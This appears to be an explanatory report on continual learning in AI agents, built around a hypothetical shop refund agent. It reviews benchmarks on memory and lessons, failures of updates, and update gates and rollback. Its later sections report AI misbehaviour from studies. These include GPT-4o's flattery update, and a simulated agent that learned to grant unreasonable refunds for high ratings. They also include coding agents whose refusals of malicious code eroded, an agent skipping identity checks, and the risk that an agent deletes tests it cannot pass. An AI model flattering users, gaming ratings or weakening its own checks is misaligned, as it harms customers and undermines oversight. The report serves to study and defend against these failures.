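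Sutton goes further than Patel. He wrote a paper with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes the paper as predicting a shift from human data to learning from an agent's own interactions. Sutton and Silver expect agents to work in long streams of experience and to receive rewards based on the results of their actions, rather than on people's advance judgments of those actions.

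Sutton and Javed add that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", which conflicts with Patel's idea of practising in simulations. For the shop, their argument is strongest for problems that keep changing, such as fraudsters' methods, and weaker for the voucher rule, which stays the same until the shop changes its policy.

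### The case that longer inputs and broader training are enough

Amodei accepts that learning on the job would be useful but doubts it is essential. He told Patel that broad training gives models more knowledge than any employee has, and that models also learn from the input they are given. A million tokens of input is as much as a person could read in days or weeks. He thinks broad training and learning from input may be enough to produce AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and will at least get most of the way there.

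His main example is programming. A new engineer might need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read the code at the start of a task. Amodei says that users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complain that it doesn't know their code. Patel replies that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what a worker needs to know. The refund agent's job is only partly documented, since the shop has written down its refund policy but not how to recognise a worn seam.

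Amodei describes longer inputs as an engineering problem of training models on longer texts and finding enough memory to run them. If he is right, an agent could eventually keep months of one worker's experience in its input. But the shop runs the equivalent of hundreds of workers, and even an input of 100 million tokens would hold less than one day of its conversations. The shop would still have to choose or summarise what the agent sees.

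He also expects progress on continual learning itself. Transformer reports that in August 2025 he called it "not as difficult as it seems." In February 2026, he said Anthropic was working on it and had a good chance of solving it within one or two years. As of August 2026, the usual method was still to insert text files into the model's input, according to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, which treats nightly weight updates as a future possibility.

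Patel's position has moved closer to Amodei's. In mid-2025, he did not expect a solution within the next few years, but in June 2026 he described what continual learning might look like by the end of 2027. They still disagree, partly about the goal. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in Transformer's article that today's models could transform the world without continual learning. That could be true even if no model ever edits Patel's videos as well as an editor who has worked for him for six months.

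### Observations that would separate the views

In a discussion of that editing job with Patel, Amodei predicted that an agent will be able to do it after studying past episodes, the history of edits and listeners' comments, and asking questions. He puts roughly even odds on this happening within one to three years. If such an agent matched an experienced editor without changing its weights, Patel's claim about notes would be hard to defend.

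For a more controlled test, the shop could give four copies of one model the same six months of conversations and corrections. One copy would keep notes in a well-designed memory store, another would have its weights trained every night, a third would get as much of the record as fits into a very long input, and a fourth would learn nothing. The shop would then compare them on the following month's conversations, at the same total cost, and check whether each could still do everything it did before.

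All three learners should handle vouchers well, because a note can state the whole rule. The photographs would be more informative. The result would support Patel if the trained copy judged them much better and kept improving while the others levelled off. It would support Amodei if the copy with notes did equally well, or if the gap shrank with each new generation of models. CLaaS is an early version of this experiment, but it would need a much stronger memory store as the baseline.

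It would also be informative if weights trained separately for each customer, using only that customer's data, did better than notes. That would show that training no longer needs millions of users who all teach the model the same thing. Cursor says it is exploring models tailored to particular organisations.

Notes are also easier to move to a new model than trained weights are. Suppose the shop trains its agent for six months, and then a new model with no experience of the shop judges the photographs better. The adapter was trained for the old model's weights and will not generally work with the new one, so the shop would have to train again from its stored records. Its notes could move to the new model immediately, as notes did between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 in the banking experiment.

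## Whether lessons from experience carry over to new cases

An agent that learns from its own work starts from events that have already happened, as does an engineer who repairs it. The agent's learning therefore protects customers from unseen failures only if its lessons apply beyond the events that produced them.

### Four tests of a lesson

Suppose the finance staff correct the $80 refund for the $60 jacket, and the agent writes a lesson. Its behaviour in four later cases would show how broadly it applies the lesson.

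| Test | What the agent meets next | A lesson that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The same task again | The same jacket, bought with the same voucher | "Refund $60 for this jacket" |
| A variant | A $50 shirt bought with a 10% voucher | "After a voucher, refund what the customer paid for the item" |
| A different task with the same cause | The customer exchanges the jacket for one that costs $70 | "Use the amount paid, not the listed price, in every calculation" |
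| A new kind of failure | A customer pastes in a fake notice from the courier | "Check facts in the shop's own systems before paying" |

In the exchange, the customer paid $60 for the item she is returning and wants a $70 jacket, so she owes $10. An agent that credits her with the returned item's listed price of $80 would pay her $10 instead.

The broadest of these lessons could stop the fake notice, but it could also lead the agent to reject a claim of a broken zip because no system has a record of it.

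An engineer's repair can pass some of these tests too. The improved lookup tool should help with the jacket, the shirt and the exchange. A learning agent therefore has no automatic advantage on unseen cases. To have one, it must write lessons that apply to more cases than a competent engineer's repair does, or write them before the engineer makes the repair.

### Telling learning apart from ability

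A model can score well without learning anything from experience, as Asawa points out in *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026). If the refund agent handles 95% of conversations correctly in June, its model may already have been that good in May. Even if the score rose between May and June, June's customers may have had easier problems.

Researchers therefore separately measure how well an agent picks up new lessons (plasticity), how well it keeps what it could already do (stability), and how well a lesson works on cases unlike the one it came from (generalisation). Stability strongly affects long-run results because, as *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) notes, a damaged skill lowers the agent's average on every later task until the agent relearns the skill.

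Plasticity and forgetting are easy to measure badly. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), which arranges software problems into sequences, defines plasticity as the average success rate on each task immediately after the agent has processed it. An agent that solves 80% of tasks but never learns anything would therefore have a plasticity of 80%, and it would show no forgetting because it has learned nothing it could forget.

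Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, avoid this problem by running each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start every time. The difference is the gain:

gain = score with experience − score without experience

To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the gain by the most the system could have gained:

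normalised gain = (score with − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 90% both ways has a gain of zero. One that rises from 50% to 65% has a gain of 15 points, or 30% of the possible 50. The shop might still prefer the agent that scores 90%, so it needs to know both the score and the gain.

Measuring the benefit of experience requires comparing an agent that has it with an otherwise identical agent that doesn't. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* how they nearly made a misleading comparison between their memory system at IBM and a rival called ACE. On the same benchmark and model, the agent with their system scored 89.3% and the agent with ACE scored 80.4%. But the two agents had different instructions, and without any memory they scored 79.8% and 72.0%. Memory therefore added 9.5 and 8.4 points, so the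 two systems were about equally useful.

The environment can also change between attempts. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes training on phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes and nothing on the phone can undo a social media post. The system leaves most changes in place between tasks but periodically does a full reset so that leftover changes do not make the tasks trivial. The shop would have a similar problem if its agent tagged an order "pay $60" on the first attempt. The next attempt could succeed because of the tag, even if the agent remembered nothing. A fair control would be an agent without memory that starts from the same tagged order.

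### The same task again

The banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues showed that agents can learn to repeat a task correctly. However, agents often fail to do so when other work comes in between.

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry lessons over to new cases, using 1,821 recorded runs of tasks that include text adventures, household chores, shopping and travel planning. AI annotators marked where each run went wrong and why, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the main failures. In the learning test, an agent studies one recorded failure and then up to nine runs without that kind of failure. The researchers then put the agent in a situation just before a similar mistake and check whether it avoids it.

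Some tests on Jericho, a set of text adventures, returned the agent to exactly the situation it had studied. With nine other runs in between, the best of six learning methods avoided the mistake only 36.4% of the time. An agent without memory avoided 30.1% of mistakes across all the Jericho tests, although that average also includes other situations.

One reason is that the models often failed to identify what had gone wrong. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether a recorded run contained a failure, where it happened and what caused it. Both models correctly judged whether there was a failure about 94% of the time, but they answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of runs. Even when the researchers told GPT-4.1 which steps to look at, it chose the correct category of failure only 56% of the time.

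Diagnosing the cause of a mistake correctly mattered more than finding the step where it occurred. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided a repeat in 48.5% of cases if all three answers were correct and in 37.3% otherwise. The published figures also imply that agents avoided a repeat in only about 21% of cases when the model found the right step but misdiagnosed the cause, compared with 39.6% when it failed to find the step at all. Some situations may be harder both to diagnose and to handle, so misdiagnosis may not explain the whole difference. But the result is what one would expect if wrong diagnoses lead agents to record misleading lessons. For example, the refund agent might correctly blame its payment request but wrongly decide that it had mistyped the amount, and then write a confident note about typing.

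Newer models would probably do better than these two, but the ones Zheng and colleagues tested still had trouble finding the decisive step in long traces.

### Variants in a familiar environment

Continual Learning Bench mainly tests agents on variants of problems they have already seen. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer. The questions differ, but an agent that remembers how the database works can answer later ones with much less effort.

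The other tasks cover radio monitoring, sales forecasting, disease outbreaks, software and poker. Domain experts checked that each task contained something an agent could learn from experience. The table below shows some of the results, averaged over five runs. A score of 0% matches GPT-5.4's performance without experience, and 100% is the maximum.

| Way of keeping experience | Model | Score | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
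|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored facts | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history in the input | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
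| Notes the model writes for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes the model writes for itself | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Of the two agents that write notes, GPT-5.4 had the higher score, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more than twice as much from its experience.

Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than ACE and the notes, but Mem0 gained as much as the full history with GPT-5.4, and the margin of error for that full-history result was about nine points. The sequences were also short, with 90 items in the radio task and 40 in the database task, whereas the shop's full history would not fit into the input.

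The leading system clearly improved at sales forecasting and radio monitoring but barely at software, poker or epidemiology. In epidemiology, coincidental patterns in the data seemed to mislead the agents.

Asawa and colleagues also often saw models keep incorrect early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Halfway through the database task, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some correct lessons become wrong. To measure how well older lessons survive such changes, they calculated the gain on the first item after each change, before the agent had any feedback on the new version. They call this stability, although it also tests generalisation. ACE and the GPT-5.4 agent with full history had almost no gain on these first items, so nearly all their gain came from repeated practice on the same version. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tested eleven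 model variants on office-style work, also describes continual learning as a key challenge for current agents.

Jayaram and colleagues report an example from a live product, an expense assistant on IBM's watsonx Orchestrate platform. The assistant tried to submit a receipt in an unsupported image format and had to submit the claim twice. When another employee later sent a receipt in a different unsupported format, the assistant retrieved a lesson from the earlier run, converted the file first and submitted the claim once. The shop would want a lesson to carry over in the same way from a $60 jacket to a $45 shirt, but this is only one example.

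### Different tasks with the same cause

IBM's main experiment gives the best evidence that lessons can help with different tasks. Its system, altk-evolve, builds on the method of Fang and colleagues. An agent works through practice tasks, and the same model writes one to three lessons about each run, knowing whether the run actually succeeded. The system then merges near-duplicate lessons into guidelines. Jayaram and colleagues tested the agents on 168 new tasks from AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps.

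| Model | Guidelines written | Tasks completed without memory | With all its guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 207 | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| GLM-5 | 72 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 79.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87 | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 199 | 39.9% | 51.2% |

Only the gains for DeepSeek and gpt-oss are clearly larger than chance variation. When the researchers repeated identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure, and they treat any difference below about five tasks as noise. DeepSeek's score also rose from 60.4% to 72.9% on a harder set of 417 tasks.

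The best number of guidelines depended on the model. DeepSeek kept improving as it received more guidelines. The weaker gpt-oss did best with about 29 selected guidelines, which raised its score to 55.4%. This figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers compared four settings on the test tasks themselves. The figures in the table do not have this problem, because the researchers decided to test the full sets before any test run.

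Rare lessons were useful. An early version condensed DeepSeek's experience into 12 sensible rules, which improved its result by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set of 191 guidelines. Of those 191, 144 each came from a single lesson. A shop that kept only the lessons its agent had learned many times might therefore lose much of the benefit.

A lesson that appears often can also be wrong. Under one popular guideline, the agent kept requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app's default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and missed the rest. An engineer reworded the guideline so that the agent would set an explicit limit and continue until a page came back empty. Jayaram and colleagues say they would not run such a memory unattended without some check on whether its lessons are correct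 or current.

Lessons about paginated results apply to both emails and payments, so some of the improvement probably came from tasks that differed from earlier ones but had failed for the same reason. However, the study does not separate these from simple variants of earlier tasks. It is also hard to trace the benefit to particular lessons, because the tasks that improved were no more similar to the guidelines the agent had retrieved than the tasks that got worse were.

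The results for customer service are less certain. On 40 held-out shop tasks from τ-bench, IBM's CUGA assistant improved from 51.7% to 55.8% with 12 guidelines. The gain is about two tasks per trial, which the researchers acknowledge is within the noise. IBM also has an interest in the result because it uses the system in its products.

#### When earlier experience gets in the way

In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had an agent practise one kind of task and then a related one. In a simulated household, it first learned to put an object somewhere, then to clean an object and put it somewhere. In a grid world, it first learned to reach, pick up or open things, then to find objects. The agent stored either complete records of its runs or short insights drawn from them. The table shows its success on the later task.

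| Environment and memory | No memory | Practised only the later task | Practised both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, complete records | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Household, insights | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| Grid world, complete records | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| Grid world, insights | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% |
| Grid world, insights stored one by one | 49% | 32.0% | 47.0% |

The difference between the last two columns is called forward transfer. It was negative for complete records, because the agent copied procedures that left out the cleaning step. It was positive for insights, which contained more general advice such as where to look for an object. Each result comes from two runs on 100 test tasks, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

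Forward transfer can mislead because, like a score without a baseline, it does not show whether an agent did better than one with no memory. Storing insights one by one produced the largest transfer, 15 points, but the agent did slightly worse than one with no memory. In the household setting, storing complete records produced negative transfer, but the agent did much better than one with no memory. The agents had practised the later task by the time they were tested on it, so the experiment does not show whether the earlier lessons would have been enough on their own.

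In the household, with complete records, earlier practice reduced success by 26 points on tasks the agent could not solve without memory and slightly increased it on the others. The shop's average could therefore improve while its most difficult customers got worse service.

New lessons can also keep an agent from finding old ones. In the grid world, storing insights one by one reduced success on the earlier task by ten points. The old insights were still in memory, but searches mostly returned newer, nearly identical ones. After a busy Christmas, thousands of notes about late parcels could make the voucher lesson harder to find in the same way.

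BenchTrace tests more directly whether lessons carry over between different tasks that share a type of mistake. In Jericho, agents using any of the six learning methods scored lower than the agent without memory immediately after studying a mistake from a different part of the benchmark. Huang and colleagues attribute this to agents applying specific lessons too rigidly, and found that the harm lessened as the agents saw more varied runs. Their categories group mistakes by kind, such as going round in a loop, but two agents may loop for different reasons, so the test is somewhat harsher than giving the refund agent an exchange in which the listed price causes exactly the same error.

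#### When lessons are likely to help

Results depend heavily on how much the tasks have in common. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, built sequences in which later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For the refund agent, such a sequence might contain a voucher refund, an ordinary exchange, and then an exchange of something bought with a voucher. Across coding, research and language tasks, memory designs differed clearly on these sequences but little on ordinary ones without planned overlap. On the ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) similarly has an agent learn two basic tasks before attempting a harder one that builds on them.

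A benchmark of closely related tasks can therefore overstate how much the memory will help the shop, and a random mixture can make a useful memory look worthless. The shop would have to test the memory on the mixture of tasks its customers bring.

Agents also have to judge whether an old lesson fits the present case. *PATH-Bench* (2026) identifies this judgement, rather than storage, as the main bottleneck. In one of its coding tests, a memory system raised scores on new tasks by about seven points but lowered them on earlier tasks by about 16. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that the same code-repair skills could improve or harm overall performance, depending only on the tasks for which the agent was allowed to retrieve them.

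Letting each kind of task retrieve only its own lessons would prevent some harm, but it would also prevent some of the carry-over that makes learning valuable. If the shop restricted the voucher lesson to refunds, for example, the agent would not find it during an exchange.

It is unclear which models benefit most. *LifeMem* (2026) reports larger gains for weaker models. *REM* (2026) found that the same memory helped mid-level coding agents but made the strongest ones worse. IBM's strongest model did not get worse, but it had little room to improve. A team that upgrades its model should check again whether its agent does better with its notes than without them.

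### New kinds of failure

None of these studies separately measures what matters most to the critics, which is whether lessons from some kinds of failure make an agent less likely to fail in an entirely different way. Some of the AppWorld tasks that IBM's agents newly completed may have involved such failures, but the researchers did not count them separately. The closest evidence is not encouraging, since gains on AgentCL's held-out tasks were often limited.

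*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo* also makes a theoretical argument against expecting much from notes. It claims to prove that an agent whose memory works only by retrieval can look up similar cases but cannot apply an abstract rule to a new combination that does not resemble anything in its store. The paper contrasts this with human memory, which gradually turns individual experiences into general knowledge.

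The argument is strongest for an agent that stores examples and searches for close matches. It is weaker for IBM's DeepSeek agent, which received all 191 guidelines on every task and so did not have to find a match. Such an agent would receive a general instruction to check facts in the shop's systems even if the fake courier notice resembled nothing in its memory. An experiment would be needed to find out whether the agent would apply the instruction.

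The shop could test whether lessons carry over by hiding one kind of failure from the agent. It would remove every conversation involving a fake notice from the agent's experience and let the agent learn from the rest. Simulated customers would then send fake notices to this agent and to an identical one without memory. If the agent without memory failed 10% of the time, the shop would need about 430 simulated conversations with each agent to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 5%. It would then have to repeat the experiment with other hidden failures, such as refunds split across two cards, because one lesson might happen to cover fake notices and nothing else.

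## How continual updates cause failures and how they are checked

An update that teaches an agent something useful can also make the agent worse. The feedback behind the update may reward the wrong behaviour, rewriting a good lesson may garble it, a newly learned skill may reduce performance on other tasks, and the agent may become less careful about harmful requests. People can also deliberately give an agent false feedback, and *MemEvoBench* (2026) found models susceptible to biased feedback and contaminated memories.

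### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

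OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. User feedback therefore contributed to the failure but was probably not the only cause. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

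The update had done well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the release liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence the new reward used, so it was unlikely to reveal that those ratings were misleading.

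An agent that updates itself by writing its own notes can make the same mistake as GPT-4o, which did not update itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated customer-service agent with a memory over 100 rounds, checking it on ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was one simulation with an older model, but the shop's agent would have many chances a day to draw the same conclusion.

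### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Suppose the refund agent has one note to refund what the customer paid for the item after a discount, and another to include the delivery charge if the parcel never arrived. A nightly process merges them into "Refund what the customer paid." The customer with the $60 jacket paid $90 for her whole order, so the agent might now refund $90. Both original notes were correct, but the merged note omits the conditions under which each applied.

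Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how repeated memory updates affected GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles from a version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. The model solved all 19 without memory. It then went through them repeatedly, updating its notes after each puzzle with the correct solution available. After ten rounds, it solved only 10. (The abstract says the model failed on 54%, which appears to swap successes and failures.) When it wrote its notes on all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19, so the solutions themselves did not cause the decline.

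A larger repeat of the experiment found a smaller but still serious decline. On 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least sometimes without memory, its average success rate fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

Another experiment compared ways of updating the memory over 400 steps:

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
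| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but did not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

Scores rose by about 21 points when the model was barred from rewriting notes but could still delete them. When it could only add notes, hiding the old ones raised scores by 20 points. Rewriting notes and building on earlier mistakes therefore both seem to hurt performance.

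Newer models also improved at first and then declined when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its starting score. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and summarising them only selectively. The shop could archive its conversations, subject to its privacy rules, and use them to rebuild a damaged note.

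### Skills that spoil other tasks

A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills or none, and found 307 cases in which a skill seemed to do harm. The agent failed the task in 125 of these cases, and in the other 182 it succeeded but used more time and tokens, at least one of which more than doubled.

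Only two of the 125 failures came from using a skill on a task outside its scope. In 82, the skill was about the right subject but led the agent to get a required part wrong or leave it out. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to give net exports as a percentage of GDP. It followed a skill and reported the ratio without converting it to a percentage, so its answer was 100 times too small. The comparison run got the scale right. Searching for more relevant skills would not prevent failures like this.

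The extra cost came mostly from unnecessary work. Excessive testing and checking was the main cause in 67 of the 182 cases, so a lesson such as "verify everything twice" can be harmful even when it never causes a wrong answer.

Dong and colleagues deliberately looked for harm, so their 307 cases do not show how common it is. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) gives a better idea, classifying two of 98 software skills as harmful, four as helpful and 92 as having no detectable effect. The worst skill reduced the share of tests passed from 83.2% to 66.2%. Also, 87 of the 125 failures came from comparing one skill with another, which shows that a better skill existed but not that the agent would have done better with none. *SkillsBench* (2026) does describe cases where using a skill was worse than using none, because a generic recipe displaced a stronger approach that the model used by itself.

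These were mostly curated or publicly shared skills rather than lessons the agents had learned, but rules that agents write for themselves can do similar damage. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposed 2,306 rules. The system rejected 383 after replaying old cases, including 211 that had helped with the failure that prompted them but made protected behaviour worse. The shop's handover instruction had the same problem. Those 211 rules are about 9% of all the proposals, but the true share could be higher because the tests protected only a limited set of behaviour.

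### Caution that wears away

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. They had a coding agent work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies. With those strategies in its input, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4% before the exercise, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

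Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules partly helped. Refusals rose to 66.9% and successful harmful requests fell to 13.1%. The experiment compared the agent's own strategies with no strategies, so the effect could come from their content or simply from a long input about getting code to work. Testing the agent with an equally long but unrelated input would help separate these explanations.

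Changing the weights can have a similar effect. Models trained on data they had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

More experience may not reverse the decline in safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents every 20 steps in a simulated household. Harmful requests soon began to succeed much more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Agents run for more than 800 steps became even less safe.

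*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies another problem, in which a lesson is safe where the agent learns it but dangerous later. Suppose the refund agent learns from hundreds of honest customers that conversations go more smoothly without an identity check. Skipping the check will seem to work until someone asks where another customer's parcel is going and the agent tells them.

### Why test results expire

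All four problems are harder to catch because the team tests one version of the agent, and each later change makes the results weaker evidence of how the agent will behave for customers.

If the shop reads 300 random conversations in a week and finds no payment to the wrong customer, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1%, provided the agent stayed the same all week. If the agent rewrites its memory every night, the sample covers seven versions with about 43 conversations each, and 43 clean conversations only support a bound of about 7%. The 1% bound still applies to the average over the week, but not to each version. To get the same assurance for each version, the team would have to read 300 conversations a day.

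Earlier test results can still be useful after an agent is updated. If the update only adds a note about one courier's delivery times, most of the evidence about how the agent handles voucher refunds should still hold. Retraining the agent's weights could affect any of its behavior, and could make it lose existing skills through catastrophic forgetting. But a team can't always tell which behaviors a change will affect. If every customer has a separate memory, there may also be thousands of versions of the agent in use at once.

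Small losses in accuracy can add up without any update failing a test. If each nightly update lowers the agent's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, too little for the shop's tests to detect, the agent will lose three points in a month. Comparing each version with a fixed one from several months ago, as well as with yesterday's, would make the decline easier to see.

Averages can also hide rare but large losses. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten configurations of agents on simulated trading tasks. With one learning method, scores on earlier tasks fell slightly less often than they did for an agent that did not learn (20.8% of the time against 23.6%), but the average drop was 5.6 points, against 3.1. A team that tested only one sequence of updates could easily have missed the larger drops.

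### Taking a lesson through an update gate

An update gate is the set of tests and approvals that a proposed change must pass before it reaches users. The refund agent's voucher lesson could go through this gate in five stages.

The first is to record where the lesson came from. The shop links it to the jacket conversation, the finance staff's correction, and the versions of the model and tools in use at the time. If the staff later realize that their correction was wrong, they can find every lesson that depended on it.

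*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called KEEL that keeps such records for each claim in a skill. A claim may start as a draft and becomes provisional when another task supports it. KEEL confirms it once later use succeeds. If evidence contradicts the claim, KEEL hides it from the agent but keeps the record. On 166 tasks in which an agent could learn from earlier, related ones, KEEL raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 44.0% to 65.7%, but lowered the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37.3% to 28.9%. The smaller model may have been worse at judging the evidence, at using the notes, or both. For Opus 4.6, the average cost per task rose from $0.19 to $0.80.

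The second stage is offline testing on old and new cases. *GRASP* (2026) tests each proposed skill on a balanced set of cases the agent previously failed and cases it previously passed, none of them from the batch that prompted the skill. The skill must fix more cases than it breaks and stay within a strict limit on broken ones. If it breaks any, the system tries to narrow when the skill applies. The shop would test the voucher lesson on discounted and full-price orders, exchanges, requests for other customers' addresses and fake courier notices. It would include the last two because even a lesson about refunds could make the agent less cautious.

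The agent should not be able to change these tests, since deleting a difficult test is easier than passing it. *RegenHarness* (2026), a system for robot agents, prevents the component that proposes updates from weakening the rule for accepting them.

The third stage is a limited release. The shop can start with a shadow run, in which the new version processes copies of live conversations but only the old version replies to customers or pays refunds. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) puts this run after compatibility checks and tests in an isolated environment. The shop can then use the new version for 1% of conversations, or 1,000 a day. If the lesson causes an error in one conversation in 200, it will affect about five customers a day instead of 500. The shop should compare these conversations with the other 99% from the same day, so that it doesn't mistake the effects of a busy Saturday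 for effects of the update.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that an update's local success is evidence that it is useful but does not authorize its broader reuse. For instance, a note that works for one shop's vouchers could be wrong for another shop owned by the same company.

The fourth stage is monitoring after the release. The shop can count handovers to staff and reversed payments, track the average refund, and keep checking a random sample against the orders. This monitoring is needed even after a limited release, because a day's 1,000 trial conversations will usually miss a rare error.

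The last stage is rollback. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating it as a tested recovery procedure, because the shop may have to restore the tools' earlier versions and a snapshot of the memory as well as the old instructions. Restoring a snapshot from last Monday removes the bad lesson along with every good one learned since. If the shop deletes only the bad lesson, later notes based on it may remain unless the shop can use the origin records to find them.

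Some effects of an update cannot be undone, however quickly the shop rolls it back. Staff can try to recover an overpayment, but they can't make someone forget another customer's address. The shop therefore needs stricter controls on actions that can have such effects before it releases an update.

### What a gate can miss

A gate built only from past failures does not test for problems missing from the traces those failures came from. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that checks on earlier skills protect only the skills they test. If none of the shop's tests involves an exchange, a lesson can improve refunds, break exchanges and still pass the gate. The gate also needs simulated customers, cases from hazard analysis and fresh random conversations.

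Even a well-chosen test case can fail to distinguish a safe update from an unsafe one. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that must reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The robot gets there with the same score and number of steps under either of two updates, but under one it knocks the sushi aside. A checker that sees only the score and number of steps must accept both updates or reject both, whatever its threshold.

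DoppelVet creates an alternative update that gets exactly the same results as the proposed one but behaves visibly differently. For the refund agent, two lessons might both lead to a $60 refund, while one also makes the agent look up the customer's address for no reason. If DoppelVet cannot find such an alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged. Otherwise, it replays both updates from the same starting point and asks a language model twice which is less safe, swapping their order the second time.

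Duan and colleagues report that, averaged across nine judging models, the chance of rating a harmful update as riskier than a harmless one rose from 76% to 94% in simple simulated worlds and from 68% to 83% in customer-service conversations. The comparison shows only which of two updates looks safer, so both could still be unsafe.

Adding more tests helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* gives a simple condition for when a gate improves the agent on average:

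πaG > (1 − π)bL

Here π is the share of proposed updates that are beneficial, a is the share of beneficial updates that the gate accepts, and b is the share of harmful updates that it accepts. G is the average gain from a beneficial update, and L is the average loss from a harmful one.

Suppose the agent proposes 100 lessons, of which 60 would each prevent five failures a day and 40 would each cause 20. Accepting them all would prevent 300 failures a day and cause 800. A test that accepts 80% of the good lessons and 10% of the bad ones would prevent 240 and cause 80. If the shop adds a second test that also accepts 10% of bad lessons, and the two tests' errors are independent, only 1% of bad lessons pass both. If both tests miss the same bad lessons, 10% still pass. OpenAI had a version of this problem with GPT-4o, because user ratings influenced both the training and the trial.

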